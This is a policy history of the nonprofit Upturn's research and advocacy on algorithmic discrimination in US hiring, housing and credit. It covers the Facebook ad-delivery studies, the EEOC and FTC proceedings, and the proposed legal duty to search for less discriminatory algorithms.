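# Upturn's influence on US federal algorithmic accountability and AI policy

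## How Upturn came to treat algorithms as a civil-rights question, 2011–2020

Upturn is a nonprofit organisation in Washington, D.C., that studies how companies and governments use technology and presses for changes in law and policy. Much of its work concerns automated decisions about jobs, housing, credit, policing and public benefits, and how they can harm groups protected by civil-rights law. David Robinson and Harlan Yu founded it in 2011 as a consulting firm, according to Upturn's *About* page, and advised nonprofits and foundations on subjects including surveillance, voting and consumer privacy. The firm was called Robinson + Yu until it became Upturn in 2015, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups. It became a nonprofit in 2017. Yu, a computer scientist by training, remained executive director until 2026, according to the FrameWorks Institute's *Harlan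 Yu* profile.

Foundations have paid for at least part of the work. The Ford Foundation supported Robinson + Yu's *Knowing the Score* (2014), a guide to new kinds of credit data, and the MacArthur Foundation describes Upturn as one of its grantees.

### Two kinds of discrimination and three grades of influence

US law recognises two main forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means disproportionately harming a protected group through a seemingly neutral practice that lacks sufficient justification or has a less harmful alternative. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law and the ban on credit discrimination, gave an example of each in *Big Data* (2016). A lender that offers single people worse terms than married people commits disparate treatment, even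 if its data show that single people repay less reliably. A lender that bases decisions on zip code may cause a disparate impact, because some ethnic groups are concentrated in particular zip codes.

A disparate-impact case has three steps. The plaintiff first shows that a specific practice harms a protected group more than others. The company must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business need. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by identifying another practice that meets the same need with less harm. In the zip-code example, the plaintiff would compare approval rates across ethnic groups, the lender would show that zip codes help predict default, and the plaintiff might answer that rent-payment records predict default about as well with a smaller gap in approval rates. Upturn's later work on less discriminatory algorithms grew out of the third step.

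The doctrine matters for algorithms because a model can produce unequal results even when nobody intended them or gave the model data on race. The doctrine still allows a company to keep a practice that disadvantages one group if the company has a good justification and no workable alternative.

Upturn cannot make rules or bring enforcement actions for the government, so it depends on others to act. Its strongest procedural route is to comment on a proposed regulation, because the agency must consider comments and answer the significant ones when it issues the final rule. A response to a general request for information creates no such duty. Testimony to a congressional committee enters the record, but members can ignore it. A coalition letter shows officials how widely a position is held, but makes it hard to separate the signatories' individual effects.

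The evidence on whether this work mattered comes in three grades. Participation means Upturn took part, for instance by testifying or attending a meeting. A match means the outcome resembles what Upturn requested, which can happen because many groups wanted the same thing or officials had already decided on it. Credit means an official source names Upturn's work. Even credit varies in weight, since an agency can cite an organisation for one fact and adopt none of its proposals.

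### The 2014 principles and the government's big-data reports

In January 2014 President Obama asked his counsellor John Podesta to lead a 90-day review of "big data", the collection and analysis of very large datasets. On 27 February, during the review, fourteen organisations released the Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data. The signatories included the American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a large coalition of advocacy groups. In the Leadership Conference's *Civil and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time* (2014), the groups called for an end to high-tech profiling and for closer scrutiny of computerised decisions about employment, health, education and credit. They also wanted to preserve constitutional limits on surveillance, give people more control over their personal information and protect them from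 inaccurate data.

Robinson + Yu did not sign. Its companion report, *Civil Rights, Big Data, and Our Algorithmic Future* (September 2014), says the firm was the coalition's technical adviser.

The White House published its findings on 1 May in *Big Data* (Executive Office of the President, 2014). Podesta's team credited the principles to the Leadership Conference and cited them when explaining why civil-rights groups feared a digital form of redlining, the practice of denying services to minority neighbourhoods. An appendix lists "Robinson & Yu LLC" among the many organisations the team met, along with Facebook, the data broker Acxiom and the Central Intelligence Agency. The team also received 76 written submissions, including one from the Leadership Conference, but Robinson + Yu is not on the list of respondents.

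The team recommended that the Justice Department, the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) build the technical expertise to detect discriminatory impact, and plan how to investigate violations. This resembles the coalition's demand for scrutiny, though it did not require companies to do any testing. Some evidence also suggests that the civil-rights groups changed the review's focus. PBS reported in April 2014 that discrimination had emerged as an unexpected concern during the White House meetings, where civil-rights leaders described employers who rated job applicants by where they lived. The coalition can therefore claim credit, at least for framing the problem. The White House document shows that Robinson + Yu participated in the review.

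The companion report supplied the cases behind the principles. One was about Snapshot, a device that the insurer Progressive offered to drivers who wanted its best rates. Drivers earned discounts partly by staying off the roads late at night. Low-income people, many of them people of colour, are more likely to work night shifts, so they pay relatively more, and they cannot change when they drive as easily as other drivers can stop braking too hard. Robinson + Yu accepted that such prices might be more accurate for most customers. They objected that an insurer cannot tell a careful night worker from a drunk driver, and charges the worker more because of that uncertainty.

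Another case was E-Verify, the federal database that employers use to check whether new hires may legally work. Agencies shorten long names in different ways, which can cause a false mismatch, and a worker may lose a job before correcting it. In the report's foreword, Wade Henderson, the Leadership Conference's president, put the error rate for foreign-born workers at 20 times that for workers born in the United States. The Executive Office of the President cited a smaller gap, from a 2009 evaluation in which the system initially failed to confirm 0.3 per cent of citizens and 2.1 per cent of non-citizens, seven times the rate. It added that error rates had since fallen. Both comparisons can be right, because Henderson's divides workers by birthplace and the other by citizenship, and naturalised citizens are foreign-born.

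The FTC acknowledged the firm more directly. Robinson spoke at the FTC's September 2014 workshop on big data and exclusion, and Robinson + Yu submitted one of the 65 public comments the agency received. In its January 2016 report, the FTC cited Robinson and two other speakers for the concern that poor or unrepresentative data could lead to exclusion. It cited the firm's comment for the point that unscrupulous companies can use data to find the people most vulnerable to scams. This counts as credit under the definition above, but only for two observations about risk. The FTC did not attribute any policy to the firm, and it wrote the report mainly to educate businesses about existing law. It also included the view of participants who thought the concerns were overstated and expected big data to open opportunities for poorer consumers.

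A second White House report followed in May 2016, with case studies on credit, employment, higher education and criminal justice. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights welcomed it in *Civil and Human Rights Coalition Applauds Big Data and Civil Rights Report* (2016), which also recalled the 2014 principles. Three of the four subjects had also appeared in Robinson + Yu's report, but many other researchers and advocates could claim the same match in framing.

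### Hiring software

Upturn's work became more specific after it became a nonprofit. In December 2018, Aaron Rieke, who had worked on the 2014 report, and Miranda Bogen, an Upturn analyst, published *Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018). *Help Wanted* examined the predictive tools that employers were buying, across the whole hiring process. An MIT Technology Review article, *All automated hiring software is prone to bias by default*, summarised the four stages as sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection.

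Sourcing tools, such as targeted advertising and job-matching sites, determine who learns of a vacancy, so a person can lose an opportunity without applying. Screening tools score or filter applicants, often by comparing them with people the employer has hired or rated highly. If past managers favoured one group, the software can reproduce that preference as though it measured ability. At the interview stage, some vendors analysed recorded answers, including speech and facial expression, which raises problems for people whose accent, disability or appearance differs from those in the training data. Selection tools included automated background checks and predictions of what offer a candidate would accept, and those predictions could carry existing pay gaps into new contracts.

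The central finding was that the tools rarely made the final choice of whom to hire but often rejected applicants automatically, mostly early in the process. Upturn later restated this in *Essential Work*. An employer who says a human manager makes the final decision is therefore describing only the applicants who got that far. Rieke and Bogen concluded that bias would arise by default unless vendors and employers took active steps against it. They based this judgment on a review of products and how they work, and did not measure how often each product discriminates or whether the human recruiters it replaced did better.

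Upturn took these concerns to Congress. On 3 February 2020, it and the Leadership Conference wrote to the House Education and Labor Committee's Civil Rights and Human Services Subcommittee, which was holding a hearing on workers' civil rights in the digital age. The letter asked the subcommittee to ensure that hiring technology respects civil rights and recommended more transparency and oversight, according to Upturn's *Our Work*. The letter shows that Upturn participated in the debate over hiring technology. The EEOC and White House initiatives on hiring came later, including the White House's non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022.

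### Facebook's delivery of job and housing ads

The first stage in *Help Wanted* was online advertising, where Upturn could also run an experiment. Early criticism of Facebook had focused on targeting, the advertiser's choice of whom to include or exclude. Upturn was more interested in delivery, Facebook's choice of which people within that audience see the ad. Section 230 shields websites from liability for other people's content. In a November 2018 brief in *Onuoha v. Facebook*, a housing case, Upturn argued that the law should not fully protect Facebook because the company itself helped steer housing ads.

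Rieke and Bogen then joined four academic computer scientists, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski, Aleksandra Korolova and Alan Mislove, to test the claim in *Discrimination Through Optimization* (2019). They bought real ads on Facebook and held the target audience constant while they changed the budget, text or image. Facebook told advertisers the sex of the people an ad had reached but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records, which include race, to build audiences with Black voters from some regions and white voters from others. They then used Facebook's report on where each ad had run to estimate the racial makeup of the people who saw it.

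Although the researchers targeted the same people each time, their ads reached very different audiences. In the most extreme cases, the audience for lumber jobs was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white, the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85 per cent female, and the audience for taxi-company jobs was 75 per cent Black. Delivery was still skewed when the researchers made the images almost fully transparent, so that software could see them but people could not. Users' reactions to the pictures could not explain that skew, which points to Facebook's automated prediction of who would find an ad relevant. The percentages are extremes from the researchers' own campaigns and are a poor guide to the average job ad. The experiment also does not settle whether the unequal delivery is unlawful.

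In a second study, in December 2019, Rieke and colleagues at Northeastern University examined a tool that Facebook had introduced for housing, job and credit advertisers after settling with civil-rights groups that March. The tool found new users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and Facebook had removed demographic traits from its inputs. According to Upturn, the study found that the tool's audiences could still reflect demographic biases. Other user data evidently carried much of the same information as those traits.

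The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with violating the Fair Housing Act on 28 March 2019, before the delivery study, which Upturn dates to 3 April. HUD had already alleged that Facebook's delivery system could keep an ad from a diverse audience even when the advertiser wanted one. The study gave that allegation public experimental support, but it did not start the case.

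The Justice Department took the case to federal court and settled with Meta, Facebook's parent company, in June 2022. Meta agreed to stop offering the lookalike tool from the December 2019 study for housing ads, to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, and to build a system that would narrow the difference between the people eligible to see a housing ad and those who saw it. Under targets set in January 2023, Meta had until the end of that year to reduce the difference to 10 per cent or less in 91.7 per cent of covered ads by sex, and in 81 per cent by estimated race or ethnicity. The agreement was to run until June 2026.

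Both remedies match the problems that Upturn's staff and their co-authors had documented. The match is closer than most because it extends to a particular product and mechanism, but it would amount to credit only if the government had named the research as a basis for its case or its terms.

The settlement covered housing. In December 2022 Real Women in Trucking, an organisation of women drivers, filed a similar charge with the EEOC about job ads, alleging that Meta's delivery system steered them by sex and age. Such a charge is a request for the agency to investigate and is usually required before a lawsuit. Its current status is hard to determine because federal law bars the EEOC from making charges public. In September 2025 the agency decided to close pending charges based solely on disparate impact. That decision would not cover a claim that Meta used sex or age itself to choose an audience,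 which would be a claim of disparate treatment.

### Credit data and the HUD rule

Upturn did not oppose every new use of data. The CFPB uses the term "alternative data" for information that traditional credit reports from Equifax, Experian and TransUnion leave out, according to testimony by the National Consumer Law Center (2022). It ranges from rent and phone bills to social-media activity. Some of it could help people with little or no credit history get loans they would otherwise be refused.

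In 2014 Robinson + Yu had treated the question as open. The Policy and Economic Research Council, an industry-funded research group, said that adding bill payments to credit files would help most people, especially those with low incomes. The National Consumer Law Center replied that it would add negative entries to the files of poor households that fall briefly behind on utility bills, sometimes because state rules protect them from disconnection. The firm thought some of the evidence for a benefit was strong, but civil-rights groups could not check much of the data behind the industry's studies because it was proprietary.

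Rieke went further in July 2019. According to Upturn, he told the House Financial Services Committee's Task Force on Financial Technology that some types of nontraditional data can help underserved consumers get credit. Upturn had already been selective about such data in a 2017 comment to the CFPB, in which it and two partner organisations favoured data that best predict a borrower's ability and likelihood of repaying and are least likely to raise fair-lending concerns. In a joint statement in December 2019, five federal financial regulators also saw promise in alternative data, especially records of a borrower's income and spending. Their position matched Upturn's, but lenders and credit bureaus had promoted it for years.

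The dispute over HUD's disparate-impact rule concerned the legal basis for all this work. In August 2019 HUD proposed to make disparate-impact claims harder to bring under the Fair Housing Act, including through special defences for landlords, lenders and insurers that relied on algorithms. A defendant could, for example, show that the model's inputs were not close substitutes for protected traits, or that a recognised third party had produced the model and the defendant was using it as intended. Upturn objected in October that the changes would reduce plaintiffs' ability to challenge discriminatory effects from algorithmic models. Its Facebook research that December was relevant to the first defence because it showed a system producing skewed results after its designers had removed the demographic inputs.

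HUD dropped the algorithm-specific defences from its final rule in September 2020 but kept the tougher burden on plaintiffs and added a different defence for practices that predict an outcome. Upturn and many of the tens of thousands of other commenters got part of what they wanted. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the rule the next month, before it took effect, and in 2023 HUD restored the earlier standard. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority.

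## Letters and comments to the White House, EEOC, FTC and Congress from 2021

On his first day in office in January 2021, President Biden ordered federal agencies to find out how their policies held back people of color and other underserved groups. Upturn and its allies thought the White House was leaving technology out of this effort. On 13 July 2021, Upturn, the ACLU, the Leadership Conference and 24 other organizations wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

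Yu, Rieke, Duarte and their co-signatories complained in *Proposals for the Biden Administration to Address Technology's Role in Discrimination* that the Trump administration's AI policies were still in force. These included 2020 guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, telling regulators to concentrate on "encouraging innovation and growth in AI". They also objected to the government's choice of advisers for an AI research task force that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had just helped set up. None of the task force's members had focused on algorithmic bias or civil rights.

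The groups asked OSTP to help agencies write rules and guidance wherever technology was deepening racial inequality. They also asked it to give civil-rights groups and affected communities seats on advisory bodies, and to direct federal research money towards preventing discrimination.

### The housing and finance memos

The detailed proposals were in three memos to the agencies, on hiring, housing and finance, each with a smaller group of signatories. In the hiring and housing memos, Upturn and its partners wanted agencies to look for discrimination themselves rather than wait for complaints. People turned down for a job or a flat often cannot find out that a screening system discriminated against them, so an agency that relies on complaints will miss much of the discrimination.

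In Upturn's *Addressing Technology's Role in Housing Discrimination*, the groups asked HUD to develop tests for digital systems and to recommend that companies audit their own. They wanted HUD to state that an advertising platform could be liable for how it delivers housing ads, and they wanted limits on the records landlords use to screen tenants. Landlords file about three million eviction cases a year, and few end with a judgment for the landlord at trial. Many landlords still reject anyone with a filing on record. The groups compared these filings to arrest records, which do not show that a person did anything wrong.

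HUD issued guidance on both tenant screening and digital advertising in spring 2024, and withdrew it in September 2025. The FTC did less than HUD. The groups had asked it to use its power to compel screening companies to provide information for a study. In 2023 it requested public comment, and Upturn responded.

The CDIA, a trade association for consumer-data companies, attributed the housing memo to consumer groups "led by the ACLU", although the groups had named Upturn's Natasha Duarte as their contact.

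The finance memo was more technical. Bank regulators already expect lenders to control "model risk", the danger that a faulty model will lead to bad decisions and losses. In *Urging the Biden Administration to Address Technology’s Role in Financial Services Discrimination*, Yu, Rieke, Duarte and six partner organisations wanted the term to also cover discriminatory outcomes for borrowers. They asked for people independent of the lending decision to test models on actual lending results as well as the data used to build them. Lenders would have to keep their data and code so that examiners could check the work.

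The groups supported using bank-account records that borrowers chose to share, but warned that online searches, social-media history and the college a person attended could stand in for race. They also asked regulators to clarify the rules for special-purpose credit programmes, in which lenders may, under certain conditions, consider race or sex to help disadvantaged borrowers.

### The AI Bill of Rights

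OSTP published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. Its five principles were that automated systems should be safe and effective, that they should not discriminate, that they should protect people's data, that people should know when a system is being used and why it reached its result, and that people should be able to turn to a human where appropriate.

In its principle on discrimination, OSTP called on developers to consider equity during design, use representative data and guard against inputs that are proxies for protected traits. It also asked them to test for disparities before and during use, reduce any they find, and allow independent evaluation, with the results made public whenever possible. Most of these steps closely resembled ones in the 2021 memos. However, the groups had asked for regulations and investigations, and OSTP's document was not binding.

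Upturn appears three times in the White House record of how OSTP prepared the Blueprint. Duarte spoke on a panel about jobs, housing and education, alongside the chief executive of the hiring-software company Pymetrics. Jenny Yang, a Labor Department official who had received the hiring memo, moderated the panel. Upturn is also listed among the 130 respondents to a request for information on biometrics, and among the many organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce, that met OSTP. The panelists recommended explanations, human alternatives and outside audits, all of which resemble parts of the Blueprint, but OSTP did not attribute any of these ideas to Upturn.

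In January 2022, Upturn responded to a White House request for information on biometric technologies, which identify or assess people by physical traits, as face recognition does. In *Comments on OSTP's Biometrics Technologies RFI*, Paul and Yu partly criticized the request itself, arguing that most of the technologies shaping people's opportunities were older and simpler. Consumer credit scores date from the 1980s, and the statistical tools courts use to decide whom to release before trial go back at least to the 1990s. Paul and Yu argued that calling all of these technologies "AI" made the problems seem newer and more complicated than they were.

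Paul and Yu also argued that accuracy was not enough, because even a perfect face-recognition system would let the police watch more people. During the pandemic, states used face recognition to check the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits. Some claimants had no smartphone, or the software failed to match them, and they waited on hold for hours or gave up. Paul and Yu wanted agencies to audit such systems for disparate impact and to consider alternatives that did not use technology.

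OSTP's Blueprint covered any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services, whether or not the system used AI. This broad scope closely fits Upturn's argument, but it followed a year of meetings and many submissions, so nobody can trace it to one comment.

### The EEOC's rise and retreat on hiring software

Upturn had studied hiring software for several years by 2021. In *Urging the Biden Administration to Address Technology's Role in Hiring Discrimination*, Yu, Rieke and Duarte noted that as of January 2021 the EEOC had not acted on any complaint about new hiring technology. They asked the agency to use its existing powers to conduct technical studies and publish the results, and to have its commissioners file charges themselves, so that an investigation could begin without a complaint from a worker.

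They also wanted new selection guidelines. Employers still judge whether a hiring test is fair and valid by federal guidelines from 1978, which predate the Americans with Disabilities Act. Upturn and its partners feared that an employer could defend a discriminatory test under these guidelines by showing only that its scores correlated with job performance. Such a correlation may exist in the employer's data but have nothing to do with the job. Paul and Yu cited an audit of one résumé-screening tool in which two of the factors that predicted success were being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school.

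The groups also wanted employers to keep records on people whom software had screened out before they could apply, or who had given up on an inaccessible website. The Labor Department's rule on who counts as an applicant allowed employers to leave these people out.

The EEOC's chair, Charlotte Burrows, launched an initiative on AI in October 2021. The agency issued guidance on disability and hiring software in May 2022, held a public hearing in January 2023, and issued guidance on disparate impact in May 2023. According to the ACLU (2023), the 2023 guidance confirmed that Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, covers algorithmic tools, and that employers should take active steps to check them. Burrows also asked all EEOC staff to attend training on AI, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2024). These steps match the requests for guidance and public meetings,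 but the agency did not change the 1978 guidelines.

The EEOC's first settlement over automated hiring, in 2023, illustrates why Upturn wanted commissioners to file charges. The agency alleged that iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant discovered this by applying twice with different birth dates and getting an interview only with the more recent one, a test few rejected applicants would think to try.

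The Labor Department took the action that most closely matched the hiring memo. The groups had complained that its contract-compliance office, which audits federal contractors, requested no specific information about selection tools in its standard letter. In August 2023 the office began asking contractors to document their use of AI and other automated hiring systems. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1965 order that authorized the office's race and sex audits.

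#### The enforcement plan

In January 2023 the EEOC published a draft plan setting its enforcement priorities for the next several years. The draft already covered the use of AI in job ads, recruitment and hiring decisions. Representative Bobby Scott, a House committee chair, had urged the agency to include automated hiring while it was developing the plan.

Upturn's 2023 comment on the draft therefore concentrated on how the agency should use its priorities. It asked the EEOC to investigate how platforms deliver job ads, citing a truck-driving ad from Upturn's charge against Meta. Facebook had shown that ad to an audience that was 94 per cent male. Meta had promised that its new system for correcting such imbalances in housing ads would be extended to job ads, but Upturn found two weaknesses in that plan. First, the system relied on advertisers to label their job ads, which Facebook did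 not require, and the software meant to catch unlabelled ones sometimes missed them. Second, the system compared the people who saw an ad with the audience the advertiser had chosen, so if that audience was mostly male, the system could work perfectly and still show the ad mostly to men.

Upturn also criticised personality tests. Test makers define a normal score by testing a reference group, often largely white and middle-class, so the scores may misjudge people from other backgrounds. Upturn's researchers had found that most such tests had little or no relationship to the job, and that some employers asked applicants whether they questioned authority, which could screen out people likely to join a union.

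The EEOC approved the final plan in September 2023. The *Strategic Enforcement Plan 2024–2028* (2024) kept AI in hiring as a priority, and the agency said it would use commissioner charges and directed investigations where appropriate. The plan did not mention how platforms deliver job ads. Its AI wording had barely changed from the draft, so that wording cannot have come from Upturn's comment. Upturn was one of 48 commenters on the draft and was not among the 35 witnesses at the agency's listening sessions. Its research also reached the agency through EPIC (2023), a privacy group that cited *Help Wanted* in its own comment.

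Upturn and five other organisations followed up in January 2024 with a letter, *EEOC priorities on automated systems and technological discrimination* (ACLU, 2024). They asked for more guidance for employers and fact sheets for workers on their rights when employers use automated decisions or electronic surveillance, according to the National Women's Law Center's *NWLC Joins Partner Civil Society Organizations to Send a Letter*.

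#### What remains in force

The EEOC took its AI guidance off its website in January 2025. The enforcement plan lasted longer because only a majority vote of a commission with a quorum could change it, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Andrea Lucas had voted against the plan as a commissioner and, as chair, replaced it on 4 June 2026. Her priorities include discrimination arising from diversity programmes and bias against American workers, according to Cooley's *EEOC Issues New National Enforcement Plan* (2026). HR Dive reported that under the new plan the EEOC will comply with the 2025 order against disparate-impact enforcement. The law firm Jackson Lewis found that the agency did not include AI in any priority or performance measure in a separate strategic plan.

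The EEOC also announced in 2026 that it planned to end the EEO-1, a form on which employers report their workforce demographics, according to HR Dive. The 2021 hiring memo had asked the agency to consider adding disability to the form.

The statutes have not changed. Only Congress can amend them, as Mayer Brown's *EEOC Releases New National Enforcement Plan, Reorienting Agency Priorities* (2026) pointed out. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims over hiring software, and some have. In 2025, a federal judge in California allowed older applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* to proceed together with a claim that Workday's screening tools disadvantaged them. But private plaintiffs first have to find out about the software, and this difficulty led Upturn to ask for government investigations.

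### Discrimination as an unfair practice

In August 2022 the FTC invited comments on possible rules about commercial surveillance and data security. Upturn replied in November that the FTC should write a rule applying its power over unfair practices directly to discrimination. The FTC Act bans "unfair" practices across most of the commercial economy but does not mention discrimination, while the main civil-rights statutes cover particular fields, such as jobs, housing and credit.

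A practice is unfair under the Act if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Upturn argued that discriminatory practices often meet all three conditions easily.

Suppose a tenant-screening company matches court records to applicants by name alone, and this produces more false matches for Latino renters because more of them share common surnames. A renter who loses a flat over someone else's eviction suffers a substantial injury. The renter could not reasonably have avoided it, because the landlord chose the screening company and may not have shown the renter the report. The company could argue that name matching makes screening quick and cheap. That argument would be weak if checking dates of birth prevented most of the errors at little cost.

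The main objection concerns the FTC's authority. When Congress banned discrimination in housing or employment, it listed the protected groups and allowed certain defences. The FTC Act has no such list, so opponents say the agency would be deciding for itself whom to protect and in which markets. A federal court in Texas accepted a similar argument against the CFPB in September 2023. Supporters answer that Congress deliberately left the word "unfair" open and used the three conditions to limit it, so a harm that meets them is covered whether or not it also counts as discrimination under another law.

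The FTC had already adopted the theory in October 2022, a month before Upturn's comment, when it accused the car dealer Passport Automotive of an unfair practice for charging Black and Latino customers more. In December 2023 it used the same power against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Such cases bind only the companies involved, whereas a rule would have applied to everyone.

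In June 2023 Upturn and 40 other organisations urged the FTC to adopt two rules, one banning discrimination as an unfair practice and the other requiring companies to take reasonable steps to detect and address algorithmic discrimination. The FTC had proposed neither rule when Lina Khan's time as chair ended in January 2025. The two Republican commissioners had voted against opening the rulemaking process.

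In January 2024, Upturn also joined the National Health Law Program and EPIC in a complaint to the FTC against Deloitte, the consulting company behind the automated system that Texas uses to decide who qualifies for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The groups alleged serious financial and health harms to hundreds of thousands of people and asked for an investigation and an injunction. They sent further evidence that October.

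The complaint was mainly about a system that made mistakes, regardless of which group the affected people belonged to. The complaint's status is hard to establish because the FTC usually keeps investigations confidential and is not required to answer such complaints.

### Bills in Congress

Two federal bills came close to what Upturn had been asking agencies to do. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would require large companies to assess the effects of automated systems they use in important decisions, and to report to the FTC. Its sponsors first introduced it in 2019 and reintroduced revised versions in 2022, 2023 and 2025. The AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in September 2024, would go further by banning algorithmic discrimination, including disparate impact, and requiring independent evaluations before and after a system comes into use. Congress has not enacted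 either bill.

Both bills match Upturn's requests, but many other civil-rights groups had made the same requests. Upturn gave its clearest support for a bill of this kind in October 2022, when it told the District of Columbia's council that the proposed Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act was a positive step. The council did not pass that version.

### Competing priorities for AI policy

Those who favour faster adoption argue that testing requirements delay useful tools. Human recruiters, landlords and loan officers also discriminate, so keeping them in charge could do more harm than an imperfect model would. This is a serious point, and Upturn's hiring research did not compare software with the people it replaced. But nobody can know whether a particular tool is fairer than a human without measuring its results, which is what Upturn was asking companies to do. The objection is stronger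 against rules that require long paperwork for low-risk tools.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, like Upturn, told OSTP that biometric technologies were not new. Its *US Chamber RFI Response Biometric Technologies* (2022) emphasised how steadily they had improved since the 1960s, while Upturn emphasised how long people had been living with the harm.

The EEOC's current leadership has a different objection, which is that intentional discrimination is more serious and should get the agency's resources. That choice excludes most discrimination by software. iTutorGroup was an easy case because, according to the EEOC, someone had written an age limit into the program. A model that learns a preference from past hiring decisions may contain no such instruction.

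People who worry most about the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, object more broadly that comparing outcomes between groups will not reveal whether a model can help someone attack a hospital's computers or evade its operators' control. Those dangers do not depend on unequal treatment. A tool that fails everyone equally can also pass such a comparison. Paul and Yu partly accepted this last point when they wrote that even perfect face recognition would cause harm.

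In 2023, leading AI companies gave the White House voluntary commitments that dealt largely with testing and securing their most powerful models. Upturn and four other groups then wrote in August to ask that the upcoming executive order include anti-discrimination testing.

The defenders' best reply is Paul and Yu's 2022 argument that ordinary scoring and screening tools already determined who got homes, jobs and benefits, and that focusing on the newest technology would leave those tools unaddressed. That is still a good reason to regulate those tools, but it is a weaker reason to put frontier models second, because the models have become far more capable since then. Checking a lender's decisions for bias also takes different staff and legal powers from checking whether a model can break into a computer network, so an agency equipped for one cannot simply take on the other.

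## The proposed duty to search for less discriminatory algorithms

Upturn argues that a company that measures a disparity in its model's results should search for a less discriminatory algorithm (LDA), a model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity between groups. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) sets out the full case for making that search a legal duty. Logan Koepke and Mingwei Hsu, who wrote the paper with three others, worked at Upturn. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, dates the first public draft to October 2023.

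### Why an equally accurate model matters

The argument starts from model multiplicity, the existence of many models that are about equally accurate on one task but differ in other ways. Suppose a bank wants to predict which of ten borrowers will default, and the best it can do is get one wrong. Ten different models could achieve that, each wrong about a different person. With thousands of borrowers, there are far more ways to distribute a given number of mistakes, and some of those ways hurt a particular group less than others do.

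Developers narrow the range of possible models whenever they choose data, drop a variable or adjust a setting. If they compare models only on accuracy, they are unlikely to end up with the one with the smallest disparity. Black and colleagues conclude that when a model has a disparate impact, a less discriminatory algorithm almost always exists, unless the model makes no mistakes or the developer has found the least discriminatory version by luck.

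A company can defend a practice that has a disparate effect by showing that it serves a legitimate business need. The same team argued in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that it makes little sense to call a system necessary if reasonable effort would have found an equally accurate one with less disparate effect. They therefore want the company to show, as part of its defence, that it made a reasonable search for alternatives before it used the model.

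Courts usually expect the plaintiff to identify a less discriminatory alternative, but Black and colleagues argue that some appeals courts in the 1970s expected employers to address obvious alternatives themselves. They also favor putting the duty on developers because a rejected applicant has neither the data nor the computing power to build a rival credit model, while the developer is already building and comparing candidate models.

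In a reasonable search, a company would collect or estimate demographic data, test its model for disparities before and during use, try changes to the model, and adopt a better version if it found one. It would also record why it stopped searching. How much it had to spend would depend on the cost, industry practice and the size of the disparity. Black and colleagues limit the proposal to jobs, housing and credit, and say companies should not use some algorithms at all.

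### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and must choose between two models that make identical decisions about group A.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A applicants approved | 600 (60%) | 600 (60%) |
| Group B applicants approved | 420 (42%) | 510 (51%) |
| Group B approval rate divided by group A's | 0.70 | 0.85 |
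| Group B: approved, then default | 60 | 105 |
| Group B: rejected, would have repaid | 140 | 95 |
| Group B: total mistakes | 200 | 200 |

The models are equally accurate, and Model 2 approves 90 more people from group B, but 45 of them default. If a default costs the lender more than a good loan earns, Model 2 is less profitable, and the lender could reasonably argue that the two don't serve its business equally well. Black and colleagues allow for this by using accuracy as a stand-in for whatever measure of performance suits the task, which for a lender might be expected losses.

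Since 1978, federal agencies have generally treated a hiring selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Model 1, with a ratio of 0.70, falls below this rough benchmark, while Model 2 meets it with a ratio of 0.85.

The benchmark is a rule of thumb for employment, and federal credit law has no equivalent threshold. It does not account for sample size, so at a small employer one or two decisions can change the result. It can also hide large differences in rejection rates. A lender that approves 98 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another has a ratio of 0.92, yet it rejects the second group five times as often. Even if a model passes, an alternative may perform equally well with a smaller gap between groups.

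### Objections to the duty

A developer cannot compare the disparities that different models produce without knowing or estimating applicants' race or sex. Critics say that choosing a model based on those disparities is itself disparate treatment. They can point to *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than minority candidates.

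Defenders reply that the firefighters had already taken the exam and lost a result they had earned, whereas a developer compares models before applying any of them. The chosen model applies the same rules to every applicant and does not use race as an input. This reply is strongest when the developer uses demographic data only to compare finished models, and weaker when the data help train the model. No court had ruled on the proposed duty when Black and colleagues wrote their article.

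*Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024), whose co-author Barocas had also co-written the proposal for the duty, identified four mathematical limits, including the following three. A model that would have done better on past applicants may not do better on future ones. The size of each group and its repayment rate restrict which combinations of accuracy and disparity are possible. Computing the best alternative can also become impractical as the problem grows.

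Finally, Laufer and his co-authors point out that a model can meet the lender's needs and narrow the gap between groups while leaving borrowers worse off, including those in the disadvantaged group. For instance, a lender could reject more people from group A without approving any more from group B. They also found that search methods that need little computation often work well in practice. Their results are a strong argument against requiring companies to find the best possible model, but a much weaker one against requiring a reasonable search.

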